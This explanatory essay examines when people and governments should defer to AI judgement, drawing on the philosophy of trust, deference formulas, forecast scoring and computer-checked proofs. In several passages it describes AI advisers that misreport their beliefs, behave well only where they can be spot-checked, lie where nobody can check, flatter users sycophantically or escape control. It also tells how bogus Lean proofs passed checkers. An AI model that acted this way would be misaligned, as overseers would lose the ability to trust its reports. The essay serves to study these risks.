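# Why and when humanity should trust AI judgement on important questions

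## What trusting an AI's judgement means and why it matters now

An AI judgement is an AI system's answer to a question that requires weighing evidence or values rather than looking something up. For example, anyone can look up when a treaty came into force, but it takes judgement to say whether the other side will keep to it, or whether breaking it first could ever be right. People and governments now ask AI systems questions like these, and on some of them the systems know more than the people asking. Philosophers have long studied how far a layperson should defer to a human expert. AI safety researchers now study the same problem for machines, because some of the decisions ahead are large and hard to reverse.

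### Trust, reliance and deference

Relying on something means acting on the assumption that it will do what one needs. This does not require much confidence. For example, a climber may put weight on a doubtful rope because there is no other. Trusting an AI's answer means relying on it without checking it oneself, in the belief that the AI is competent and honest.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, people who trust accept some vulnerability, and past a certain point, the more they monitor someone, the less they trust that person. Trust is also usually limited to particular tasks. A patient may trust a surgeon with an operation but not with the family savings. Similarly, we can't answer "should we trust this AI?" without specifying the task.

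Trust is warranted when there is good evidence that the source is competent and honest on the kind of question being asked. Good evidence can still mislead, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, which is placed in something that really is trustworthy. A government has only evidence to go on, so justified trust is the most it can aim for.

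Deferring to a person or an AI means adopting their opinion, or letting it guide a decision, because they are better placed to judge. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) describes two errors: blind deference to systems with hidden biases or errors, and irrational scepticism, which rejects better judgements in favour of less reliable human ones. Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give a better-informed adviser, but all their theories have to avoid both errors.

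Researchers who study how people work with machines also distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice about what to do. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that reviews of this research warn against mistaking observed dependence for trustworthiness. If a ministry's staff consult a chatbot all day, this shows that the chatbot is convenient, but not that its judgement is trustworthy.

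### Can anyone trust a machine?

Several philosophers hold that one can rely on a machine but not trust it. They draw on Annette Baier, who observed in 1986 that broken trust calls for a different reaction from failed reliance. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. Baier wrote that if Kant had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed but would have had no cause to feel betrayed. She explained that trusting someone means counting on their goodwill. An alarm clock has no goodwill, so its owner has no cause to feel betrayed when it fails to ring.

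*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) turned this line of thought into a five-part test for trust: confidence that the other will do the task, belief in the other's competence, vulnerability to what the other does, the possibility of betrayal, and a motive of goodwill or commitment. Ryan argues that AI can meet the first three conditions but not the last two, because it has no emotions and nobody can hold it responsible for what it does. On this view, what people call trust in AI is reliance based on a calculation of risk. Ryan also thinks that calling it trust does harm, because the word diverts responsibility from those who develop and use the system. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* similarly treats "trusting AI" as a metaphor for trusting its designers or users.

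Ryan limited the argument to narrow AI, meaning systems for limited tasks, and left out general systems as speculative. But the point about responsibility also applies to today's general-purpose assistants. If a minister explains a disastrous decision by saying that the AI recommended it, the public still needs a person who is accountable for it.

Other philosophers argue that the trusted party need not be a person. Simion and Kelp, whose account is discussed in *Beyond the algorithm*, define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. On their view, an artefact can have obligations because it has functions, some from its designer's intentions and some from a history of successful performance. But Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, doubt that a tool can have the kind of commitments that trustworthiness requires.

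*Caveat Usor* defends a position in between. Some forms of trust require a trustee with feelings or moral standing, but one form is just an unquestioning attitude, in which the user stops asking whether the thing is working. Users should pair that attitude with epistemic vigilance, a readiness to start questioning again when they see signs of malfunction. This vigilance doesn't include actively searching for such signs, because that would be incompatible with trusting. Errors stated fluently and confidently show no such signs, so someone other than the user has to look for them.

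For a person deciding whether to act on an AI's advice, much of this dispute is about words. The advice needs to be reliable whether or not an AI can betray anyone. The part about honesty matters more in practice. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues define an honest act as one that gives the other party objective reasons to trust the agent to cooperate in what they are doing together. It follows that only systems that people may aptly treat as persons can be honest or dishonest. The AI company Anthropic names honesty as a core aspect of the character it wants for its model Claude, and discusses Claude much as if it were a person. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also bases a safety argument on honesty, but his proposed "Scientist AI" is meant to have no agency at all. Under Nejati-Mehr and colleagues' definition, a system without agency cannot be honest, so Bengio should instead speak of how reliably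 it reports the probability that the data support.

Evans and colleagues proposed a narrower definition in 2021 that avoids the puzzle about persons. An AI is honest if it states only what it believes, and truthful if what it states is true. In practice, one can check whether a system's answers match its own best estimate. But an adviser can pass that test and still deceive. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues borrow an example in which John asks his new girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week. She truthfully replies that he has been ill for two weeks, but does not mention that she had a date with him the night before. An AI adviser would mislead a government in the same way if it listed the safety tests a model had passed but left out the one it had failed. A standard of honesty for advisers therefore has to cover omissions as well as statements.

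### From Bostrom's principle to Finnveden's proposal

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a well-known statement of the idea that humanity might defer to machines on its largest questions. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. He reasoned that its beliefs on most topics would probably be more likely than ours to be true, and drew from this what he called the principle of epistemic deference: "We should therefore defer to the superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible." He had in mind the choice of which values to give a powerful machine. People may not know what they truly want or what is right, so they could delegate part of the work of finding out to the machine instead of building in their present guesses.

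The principle concerns a superintelligence, which knows better than people more or less by definition. For any actual system, somebody has to show that it knows better, topic by topic. The principle is also about what the machine believes, while people receive only what it outputs. Bostrom warned in the same book that a superintelligence need not share human values. A machine with other aims could have accurate beliefs and good reason to misreport them.

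Lukas Finnveden's *Project ideas*, a list published by the research organisation Forethought in January 2024, calls for someone to make a public case, perhaps in a book, for why and when people should trust AI about important issues. The writer would have to explain which training methods could produce a trustworthy system and which evaluations could show whether they had. The writer would also have to answer legitimate doubts, such as the concern that developers train AI on data from biased humans. The book would advise readers neither to believe surprising AI statements blindly nor to dismiss them, but to look at how developers had trained and evaluated the system.

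Finnveden saw a reason to hurry because, on many controversies, nobody yet knew which side AI-based methods would support. Until they knew, opponents might agree that a method was reliable and commit to giving it weight. Once the results are known, anyone who dislikes them has a motive to deny that the method is reliable.

### Three hopes and three fears

People can seldom be sure that a human expert wants to find the truth and report it. One reason for optimism about AI, Finnveden suggests, is that people might become far surer of its motives. In some cases, this would first require significant progress on alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers or users intend.

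AI would also make thorough investigation cheap. Societies can sometimes agree on an answer when the evidence is overwhelming, and AI could produce evidence that strong on much harder topics.

Finnveden's remaining hope is that researchers could run repeatable experiments on methods of reasoning. Developers can control what an AI has seen much more easily than what a human forecaster remembers, so they can ask it questions whose answers it has never seen, then try again with a different method. If a system keeps getting such questions right, the result supports the other hopes too, since it suggests that the system reports what it finds and that its investigations lead towards the truth. But the result supports this inference only for questions people can score. Finnveden concedes that an AI might behave well wherever people can spot-check it and still turn on them later.

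The fears come from the same abilities. An AI could have vastly more experience of conversation than any human, and could become more persuasive too. People's beliefs would then depend less on what is true and more on what the system's controllers want them to believe.

People's views could also become entrenched. Many people will probably let AI assistants select and filter what they read, which may protect them from manipulation by outsiders. Some will ask their assistants to keep them from ever adopting opinions they now find reprehensible, even though some of those opinions may be correct. Communities might press their members to do the same.

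Weaker incentives to reason well would cause harm more slowly. Until now, people and groups have partly depended on accurate beliefs to gain and keep influence. If humans can leave all decisions to AI, their own reasoning could get much worse without them losing any power. Finnveden is unsure how much this incentive ever mattered, and points out that religions have spread widely despite teaching many false beliefs.

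Persuasion and lock-in both leave people feeling confident, so people's trust in an AI is poor evidence that the AI deserves it. Finnveden's follow-up, Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), suggests a better measure, which compares an AI's ability to persuade people of true things with its ability to persuade them of anything. The second ability is easier to measure, because an experimenter can see that someone has changed their mind without knowing whether the new belief is true.

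### Four kinds of question

How much trust an answer needs depends on how anyone could find out that it was wrong. Questions fall into four kinds.

1. Questions that a proof settles. A reader with enough patience, or a proof-checking program, can verify every step of a mathematical proof, so it hardly matters who or what wrote it. The asker still has to judge whether the formal statement captures the original problem.
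2. Questions that events soon settle. Will the central bank raise interest rates next month? Is this tumour malignant? Within days or weeks the world supplies the answer, and after a few hundred of them an adviser has a record.
3. Questions that events settle late, or only after an irreversible choice. Whether releasing a new technology will cause a catastrophe is one. Here the correction comes too late to help whoever asked, and there may be no second attempt.
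4. Questions with no agreed test. These include ethics, the rest of philosophy and much of strategy. A war that never broke out does not show whether deterrence prevented it. In ethics, Finnveden notes, someone who has gone down a bad path of deliberation may not share other people's view of which paths are bad.

People most need to trust an adviser on the third and fourth kinds, where evidence of an adviser's reliability is scarcest. AI may also become competent at these later. Forethought contrasts building technology with understanding the world, which includes forecasting, policy, geopolitical strategy and philosophy. Building technology usually offers better feedback and more precise mathematical models, splits more easily into specialised parts, and attracts less political bias. Current training methods benefit greatly from strong feedback, so Finnveden finds it plausible that AI will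 learn to create frightening technologies before it can give excellent advice on handling them. All of these contrasts have exceptions, but the order in which AI gains these abilities matters a great deal to anyone who plans to leave the hard questions for it to answer later.

### A government and a stronger model

Governments already have to decide how much to rely on AI. In October 2026, US lawmakers questioned President Trump's reported reliance on a privately controlled chatbot in foreign policy and warned that its answers could be inaccurate or manipulated, according to *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (Digital Journal, 2026). Britain's AI minister ordered changes to guidance that had urged civil servants to limit their use of AI, according to *AI minister updates guidance after 'don't thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants* (Koopman, 2026).

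A harder case is a government asking AI systems whether to allow the training of a much stronger model. Finnveden singled out advice on this sort of risk as urgent. Very few people want a misaligned AI to seize power, so on this view most of the danger comes from people underestimating the risk by mistake. Finnveden's probability of an AI takeover would more than halve if people were going to hold reasonable beliefs about it, with about as much confidence as the evidence supports.

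*Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* compares AI advisers to the navigation system of a ship on a rocky river that leads to a waterfall. The waterfall stands for an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors. The crew can rely on the system to warn them away only if it reasons soundly and reports honestly. The comparison assumes the advisers are powerful but not superhuman, and either somewhat aligned or carefully built as tools.

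Relying on the judgement of AI systems seems circular if they may be misaligned. Finnveden replies that developers may have aligned systems at one level of capability while the alignment of more capable ones remains in doubt. A weaker system could then advise on a stronger one. This works only if there is good evidence that the weaker system is aligned, and its developer may be the same company that wants permission to train the next model.

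The government's question also contains all four kinds. A proof can establish that containment software meets its specification. A forecast of an existing model's scores on next month's tests can soon be checked. Whether the new model would escape human control becomes clear only after somebody has trained it. And there is no agreed test for how much risk the government may impose on the public for a given benefit. A bare "yes" from the adviser would combine the answers to all four, so the government does better to ask about each one separately.

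Before a government acts on an AI adviser's answers, it must establish that the adviser is competent and honest, and that outsiders can know this too. Both qualities matter because a competent adviser may detect a danger and conceal it, and an honest one may report an estimate that is badly wrong. Even if ministers have excellent private grounds for confidence, parliament and foreign governments would have to take their word for it. A rival state deciding whether to halt its own training run has little reason to do so.

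## How much weight to give an adviser who knows more than you

Suppose a government has good evidence that an AI adviser predicts more accurately than its own officials whether ceasefires will hold. The adviser's forecast for a new ceasefire differs from the officials'. A minister could adopt the adviser's forecast outright or weigh it against what the officials know. Philosophers have long debated the same choice for patients receiving a doctor's advice, and they disagree mainly about what people should do with the reasons they had before hearing from the expert.

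### The track-record argument

In the 1980s, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued for deferring completely. Suppose someone makes more mistakes than an authority on some range of questions. They form their own opinion first, then give the authority's answer some extra weight where it differs. When this changes their mind, they are wrong only as often as the authority, but on the remaining questions they are wrong as often as before. They would make fewer mistakes by adopting the authority's answer every time.

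Linda Zagzebski applied this argument to belief. On her pre-emption view, an authority's opinion replaces a person's own reasons. If a patient thinks their rash is an allergy and a dermatologist diagnoses an infection, her view is that the patient should believe it is an infection because the dermatologist does. The patient still remembers why they suspected an allergy but should not use those reasons.

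On the rival total-evidence view, the patient should weigh the diagnosis together with their own reasons, even if the diagnosis usually outweighs them. Dormandy argues in *Epistemic Authority* (2017) that people who have reasons for a belief but don't use them lose their justification for it. Christoph Jäger is more concerned with understanding. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016), he recommends a "Socratic" authority, who helps people see how their own considerations fit among the reasons for and against a view. A Socratic dermatologist would explain why the rash looks like an allergy and why it isn't one.

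A minister who has to decide by Friday may care more about being right than about understanding. For that minister, the most serious objection to pre-emption is that it seems to require blind trust. Suppose a trusted doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills every hour. If the patient's own reasons no longer count, how can they tell that something has gone wrong? In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021), Jennifer Lackey adds the case of an expert who preys on the people who defer. *Preemptive Authority* defends pre-emption by pointing out that some outrageous expert judgements are true, such as physicists' judgement that a solid table is mostly empty space. So outrageousness alone isn't a reason to reject a judgement, although the paper argues that laypeople who accept pre-emption can still reject some outrageous ones.

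The patient can avoid this problem by no longer assuming that the doctor is an authority on this point. The patient may be 99% sure that the doctor knows better about medicine, and 99.9999% sure that nobody should take 4,000 pills an hour. The patient should give up the first belief because it is less certain.

### What accuracy recommends

The philosopher Bokros, whose model Lange cites, tried to settle the dispute by asking only which policy makes a person's probabilities most accurate. Lackey had suggested deferring unless you are certain the authority is wrong. Bokros replies that this helps only people who can reliably spot the authority's mistakes, and they are already better judges of those questions than the authority.

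This reply works if people know how reliable an adviser is on each claim, but they usually learn only how reliable it is across a whole field. An AI that is generally better than officials at judging ceasefires may still be worse in a region that its training data barely cover.

Bokros accepts one exception to complete deference, when you have evidence that the authority lacks. For example, an amateur detective finds a clue that the police have missed. The chief inspector, who has the full file, suspects one man, but the clue seems to point to another. Ideally, the amateur would believe whatever the inspector would believe if she had the clue too. But the amateur may be unable to work that out, because the clue might fit the file in a way that only the inspector can see. The natural response is to give her the clue and ask again whom she suspects.

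People can also be unsure whether the adviser really does know better. Bokros proposes a weighted average for this case:

new probability = c × adviser's probability + (1 − c) × own earlier probability

Here c is the person's confidence that the adviser is better placed to judge. Suppose the minister gives the ceasefire a 20% chance of holding and the AI gives it 90%. If the minister is 95% confident that the AI is better placed, the new probability is 86.5%. At 60% confidence, it is 62%. The formula assumes that the minister has no evidence that the AI lacks.

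Pre-emption is the case in which c equals 1. Nobody should be completely certain of an adviser's superiority, so the total-evidence view is more accurate, but with a well-tested expert the two views recommend nearly the same thing. *Authoritative Testimony, Preemptive Reasons, and Opinionated Apprentices* (Leonard, 2025) describes pre-emption as the view that authorities differ in kind from everyone else, because only they supply pre-emptive reasons. The formula suggests that the difference is one of degree.

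For an AI adviser, c also has to cover honesty, so if the minister doubts that the AI reports what it knows, they should give more weight to their own estimate.

### Does an authority need beliefs?

Many philosophers define an epistemic authority as someone with better-founded beliefs who can pass them on. Because it is doubtful that current AI systems have beliefs, Rico Hauswald proposes a definition that doesn't require them. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell, 2026) summarises this definition of an authority as anything that indicates the truth strongly enough that a person should adopt the view it suggests. Bell objects that a tree's rings would then be an authority on the tree's age.

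Other critics think an adviser needs more than reliability to count as an authority. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise, and rejects the idea that high accuracy obliges people to rely on them. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, argues that large language models cannot be authorities if nobody can hold them accountable.

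The tree rings seem less of a problem if we are only asking how much weight to give an answer. A forester who has counted a tree's rings should replace their guess about its age with the count, even though the rings have no beliefs. The track-record argument applies to any reliable source, whether or not it has a mind.

But a chatbot, unlike tree rings, adapts its answer to the person asking. It is also harder to vouch for. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, observes that scientists accept instruments they don't understand as long as some trustworthy person does understand them and takes responsibility. The maker of a thermometer can do this. Many AI systems reach their results in ways nobody can fully grasp, so even their developers can't vouch for them in the same way. A government can still weigh such a system's answers by their reliability,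 but it needs evidence of that reliability that doesn't depend on the developer's understanding.

### Four conditions for withholding deference

Lange accepts that some AI systems could be authorities but rejects pre-emption for them, arguing that three familiar objections to it become stronger when the authority is a machine.

The first problem is uncritical deference. Even a good authority may have missed something that the user knows, but because an AI has an impressive record and its workings are hidden, users may assume that it has considered everything. The second is entrenchment, in which people get stuck in a community that has taught them to trust the wrong sources. An AI can shape what its users read without their noticing, and Lange thinks it gives fewer signs of failure, such as hesitation, than a human expert does. The third is that people who pre-empt give up their own reasons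 for the authority's judgement, and an AI may offer no reasons in return. For example, a doctor who adopts an AI's diagnosis without knowing which features of the scan mattered has no grounds for it.

The third objection applies better to an image classifier than to a chatbot, which will give reasons when asked and also expresses doubt. But these reasons and doubts help only if they reflect how the system reached its answer.

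Lange proposes that people defer to a proven AI by default, but withhold or revisit their deference in four situations:

1. The question lies outside the domain in which people have tested the AI.
2. There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same errors.
3. A comparably reliable authority, human or AI, disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

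Lange calls this a total-evidence view, but the user simply defers when none of the four conditions applies. In ordinary cases, the view therefore works much like pre-emption with a list of exceptions, which makes the list very important.

The first condition rules out many cases. For example, nobody has tested an AI's predictions about models much stronger than any that exist, so a government shouldn't defer to an AI by default on whether such a model would escape human control. Lange concludes that few current systems qualify as authorities. Narrow medical imaging systems come close if they have passed rigorous clinical tests and doctors can question odd results.

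The third condition requires the dissenting authority to be comparably reliable, so a minister can't invoke it just by finding one official who disagrees. The condition doesn't help when two AI systems with similar training make the same mistake, because the user won't see them disagree.

### Does the fourth condition let users overrule too easily?

Almost everyone knows something the AI doesn't. A patient knows how the pain feels, and a minister has read secret reports. Users often can't see what the AI considered, so they can nearly always plausibly suppose that it overlooked what they know. A loose reading of the condition would therefore let them reject any answer they disliked.

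The condition should be whether the evidence would change the answer, not whether the AI had it. Suppose a secret report, which the AI has not seen, shows that one commander wants to break the ceasefire. If the AI based its estimate on a hundred past ceasefires, many of those probably had a commander like that too, and some of them held anyway. The estimate may already allow for much of what the report reveals, so a minister who marks it down heavily would count the same danger twice.

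So it seems better to treat the fourth condition as a reason to ask again. Lange mentions this option, and it is much easier with a chatbot than with a chief inspector. The minister can describe the report and ask for a new estimate. Once the AI has considered the report, the condition no longer applies. If the estimate barely changes, the minister has learned that the report matters less than it seemed.

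This could fail if the AI is sycophantic, meaning it tends to tell users what they want to hear. It might then change its answer just because the minister pushed back. The minister's staff can reduce this risk by starting a fresh conversation and presenting the evidence without revealing which answer they favour. They can also add a plainly irrelevant fact. If that moves the estimate just as much, the first change is little evidence that the AI weighed what the minister told it.

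Sometimes the user can't share evidence with the AI, for example because secrecy rules forbid it or because the AI accepts only scans. The user then has to judge that evidence without the AI's help, and should overrule the AI only if the evidence would still look decisive to someone who knew how often the AI is right.

### When to let the adviser decide

These conditions show when to stop deferring, but not how good an adviser must be in the first place. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, give an exact standard, which they call total trust. A person totally trusts an adviser if, for every quantity X and every threshold t,

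E(X | the adviser's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t

E is the person's own expectation, the average of the possible values weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is. So if someone learns that the adviser expects at least 10 millimetres of rain, they should expect at least 10 millimetres themselves. For a yes-or-no question, X is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no, and the expectation is the probability that the answer is yes.

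Dorst and colleagues proved that total trust is equivalent to preferring to base any decision on the adviser's probabilities instead of your own. It is also equivalent to expecting the adviser's estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A measure is reasonable if you always expect your own honest estimate to score better than any other particular number you could give.

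A failure of total trust costs money. Suppose an adviser estimates the value of investments in whole dollars, and those it values at $100 or more turn out to be worth $90 on average. If the adviser chooses for a client between one of these investments and a fixed payment of $99.50, it picks the investment whenever its estimate is $100 or more, and the client then gets $90 on average. The client would do better to ignore the adviser and always take the payment.

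#### An overconfident adviser who passes

An adviser can earn total trust without being perfectly calibrated. Perfect calibration would mean, for example, that events it gives a 75% chance happen 75% of the time. *Local Trust*, a blog post based on the paper, gives the example of a weather forecaster called Alice. Its numbers, spread over 300 days, are as follows.

| Alice's forecast of rain | Days | Days with rain |
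|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 20 |
| 75% | 100 | 70 |
| 25% | 120 | 30 |
| 0% | 60 | 0 |

It rains on 120 of the 300 days, so a farmer who knows nothing else would put the chance of rain at 40% every day. Alice is overconfident when she forecasts 75%, because it then rains only 70% of the time. But the test for total trust covers all her forecasts of *at least* 75%. She makes 120 of those, and it rains on 90 of those days, exactly 75%. For a single question, the test must also hold in the other direction. Alice forecasts 25% or less on 180 days, and it rains on 30 of them, or about 17%. She passes at the other thresholds too.

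Now suppose the farmer can take a daily bet that wins $28 if it rains and loses $72 if it doesn't. The bet is worth taking only if the chance of rain is above 72%. Deciding alone, the farmer always refuses and makes nothing. Alice would take the bet on the 120 days when she forecasts 75% or 100%. She would win $2,520 and lose $2,160, a profit of $360.

The farmer can do better still by hearing each forecast and correcting for Alice's overconfidence, which means betting only on the 20 days when she is certain. This earns a profit of $560. So even someone who totally trusts an adviser may gain by combining its opinion with their own knowledge, as the total-evidence view recommends. In this case, the farmer adds knowledge about the adviser.

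#### An overconfident adviser who fails

Alice only just passes. If she had been certain on only 19 days, it would have rained on slightly less than 75% of the days in the top group, and she would have failed.

Over 200 days, another forecaster, Bob, forecasts a 50% chance of rain 100 times and a 75% chance 100 times. It rains on 50 of the days when he forecasts 50%, and on 70 of the days when he forecasts 75%. He is as overconfident at 75% as Alice, but he has no days of certainty to make up for it. If he decides whether to take the same bet, he takes it 100 times, wins $1,960 and loses $2,160. The farmer, who knows that it rains on 60% of these days, would have refused every time and avoided the $200 loss.

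Yet Bob has a better Brier score than the farmer. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if it rains, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over all forecasts, so lower is better. Bob scores about 0.231, while the farmer, who forecasts 60% every day, scores 0.240. Dorst and colleagues show more generally that expecting an adviser to get a better Brier score is not enough for total trust.

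A government that will approve a project only if it is at least 99% likely to be safe needs to know how often projects turn out to be unsafe when the adviser rates them at least 99% likely to be safe. It can't learn this by comparing AI systems' average scores on easier questions.

#### Advisers who doubt themselves

The standard theory of deference, on which you should copy an adviser's probabilities exactly, fails when the adviser isn't sure that it deserves deference. Suppose an adviser thinks there is a 70% chance that its own opinions are the best-informed ones available. If you assume that they are, you can't also copy the 70%, because you would then be both certain and uncertain of the same thing.

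A popular repair is to adopt the opinions that the adviser would have if it learned that it was the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this rule still lets you defer to an adviser who is reliably wrong. In their example, the adviser always gives the true one of two possibilities a 20% chance. Someone who thinks the two are equally likely can satisfy the repaired rule and still lose every bet the adviser makes for them.

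Total trust excludes this adviser but allows modest ones. If the adviser instead assigns the truth a probability of 90% in one case and 80% in the other, a person undecided between the two cases should let it choose. An AI that expresses doubt about its own reliability may therefore deserve deference.

#### Limits of the result

People usually defer to an adviser on some questions and not others. The equivalence with accuracy still holds for a single quantity. Dorst and colleagues also proved that anyone willing to let an adviser make every decision about a particular question must totally trust the adviser on it. In 2021 they conjectured the converse but did not prove it.

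The result also assumes that decisions combine the adviser's probabilities with the person's own values. A farmer who lets Alice place bets assumes that she wants the farmer to win. So total trust in an AI's forecasts supports using them in decisions, but doesn't show that it is safe to let an AI with its own aims make those decisions.

Finally, a government can apply the test only to what an AI reports. An AI that lied habitually would fail, but one that lied only where nobody could check would pass.

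### Choosing between advisers

Often the problem is which of two advisers to believe. In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five sources of evidence for a layperson who has to choose between rival experts:

- the arguments that each expert gives
- whether other experts agree
- appraisals by people qualified to judge expertise, including credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

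Bell argues that agreement, bias and track record should also help us choose between AI systems. These criteria help with human experts because they bear on whether a source is likely to be right, and Bell doesn't think the differences between people and machines affect this.

That seems to give agreement too much weight. Goldman warned that a guru's followers add no evidence if they would repeat whatever the guru said. The same applies to copies of one AI model. Different models may also share much of their training data, which Bell lists among the features of AI that have no human counterpart. Agreement among ten systems may therefore provide little more evidence than one system's answer.

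Arguments that a layperson can't check are weaker evidence of expertise when they come from an AI than when they come from a human. Goldman thought a layperson might still notice which expert handled objections better, but a language model can produce a fluent reply to almost any objection, whether or not the reply is right. Arguments are more useful when they contain something the layperson can check, such as a calculation or a quotation from a public document.

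Appraisals help people judge AI advisers, as they do human ones, if the appraisers are independent of the developer and test the relevant skills. An AI's credentials need more careful interpretation, because an AI can pass a medical exam while lacking clinical skills that the exam doesn't test. A person who passes has usually also spent years with patients, so their result is evidence of those skills too.

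Interests and biases still matter, but the user has to look for them in more places. The developer or whoever deploys the system may profit from certain answers. The training data may leave out certain views. The AI may also have aims of its own, which no declaration of interests would reveal.

Of the ways people judge human experts, checking their track record carries over best to AI. An AI's record can be much more informative than a person's, because testers can put thousands of questions to the same system under the same conditions. But the record applies only to the version they tested. After an update, the model may behave differently, even though it often keeps the same name.

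## Checking an AI's record where answers become known

Testers can score an AI's judgement only where somebody eventually learns the right answer. This happens in mathematics, in short-range forecasting and in much of medicine. Mathematics is the easiest case because people can check the answer itself without relying on the record of whoever produced it.

### Proofs that a computer can check

For more than fifty years, researchers tried to find out how fast a computer could multiply two large n × n matrices, which are square tables of numbers. Working out each entry separately takes about n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs about n^2.81 steps, and by 2024 others had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. Many expected the limit on the exponent to be 2. In November 2026, an AI at OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4, or 2.25.

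*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that the written proof fills 111 pages and relies on other new manuscripts. Very few people could check it by reading it. But OpenAI also released a version in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean's core program, the kernel, rejects a proof if any step doesn't follow from the ones before, whether the author was a mathematician, an honest AI or a dishonest one.

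Outsiders can repeat the check on their own computers. For Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), the auditors rebuilt all 257,771 lines of the Lean proof using only Lean's public library of mathematics. Two separately written checkers accepted it.

### What a human still has to read

A checker can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but somebody has to read the statement and the definitions behind it to confirm that it means what people think it means. That is manageable in this case because the file containing them is short. It describes programs that can add, subtract and multiply, counts each operation as one unit, and defines the exponent as the lowest growth rate that such programs can achieve.

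These programs can't divide, although the 111-page paper covers programs that can. This matters little, because Strassen showed in 1973 that avoiding division doesn't change the exponent over infinite number systems. The paper also gives a minimum number of multiplications and divisions for tables of each particular size, but the Lean proof leaves this out, so anyone who relies on that minimum is trusting the paper. In October, OpenAI withdrew three other manuscripts, none of which had a Lean version, after a sign error was discovered.

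The exponent describes how the work grows as the tables get larger and larger, so Maier expects no change to practical computing. The reader has to know this too, because a minister who heard that "AI has found the fastest way to multiply matrices" might expect faster computers.

After a proof has been checked, people can also try to understand why the result is true. Before the November result, OpenAI had released a proof that the exponent is at most 9/4, and the computer scientist Amir Shpilka wrote about it in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026). Others found their own proofs of the same bound. Jäger wanted authorities to provide this kind of understanding, but people can rely on the result without it.

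### Fooling the checker

*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which someone has built to mislead. It groups AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed with the malicious ones and recommends checking them with a tool called Comparator. A person first writes the statement to be proved in a file that the AI can't alter. Comparator then builds the proof in an isolated environment, confirms that it proves exactly that statement, and can run a second checker.

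Less thorough checks can accept a bogus proof. In *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits describes how it wrote one that Lean marked as checked. The trick shows up when the user asks Lean to list the proof's assumptions, because the list contains an extra one that amounts to trusting the program that turns Lean code into machine code.

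A worse flaw, in the kernel itself, came to light in July 2026. It allowed a specially written program to get any statement accepted, true or false, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) reports that this worked even with Comparator. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* describes a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers, that passed both Lean and a week-old copy of nanoda, the main independent checker. Nanoda had a different flaw. Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of the report, and the auditors of the matrix proof used a later version.

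People still have to trust the proof checker, but it is much easier to trust than an AI because it does one narrow job and anybody can inspect it. If somebody finds a flaw in it, they can recheck all the old proofs.

The method works only for questions that people can state formally. With containment software, for example, an engineer would still have to judge whether the formal specification covers every way out.

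### Scoring forecasts

Nobody can prove in advance that a ceasefire will hold, so people have to judge a forecaster by earlier forecasts. They usually use the Brier score, where lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

A Brier score means little by itself, because it depends on how hard the questions were. Forecasters in a desert can score almost zero, which is nearly perfect, by predicting no rain every day. Comparing an AI's score with those of skilled people answering the same questions is more useful.

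Well-calibrated forecasts can also be uninformative. The farmer in the previous section gave rain a 40% chance every day and was perfectly calibrated, since it rained on 40% of the days. But the farmer's Brier score was 0.24, while overconfident Alice had a better score of 0.146. Alice's forecasts were far more useful because she could tell wet days from dry ones. If an AI's "80%" claims come true 80% of the time, the user still needs to know how often its forecasts are more informative than the average.

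### AI against the best human forecasters

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Half of the overall score comes from "dataset" questions, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics and share prices, and half from "market" questions, taken from sites where people bet on or predict events.

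In October 2025, superforecasters were clearly ahead of the best AI model. Their Brier score, adjusted for difficulty, was 0.081, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025). GPT-4.5, the best model, scored 0.101, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. By July 2026, the institute could no longer distinguish the top systems' accuracy from the superforecasters'. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranks a system from Cassi AI first among the AI entries, with a p-value of 0.41 for the gap between it and the superforecasters. If the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values of around 0.15.

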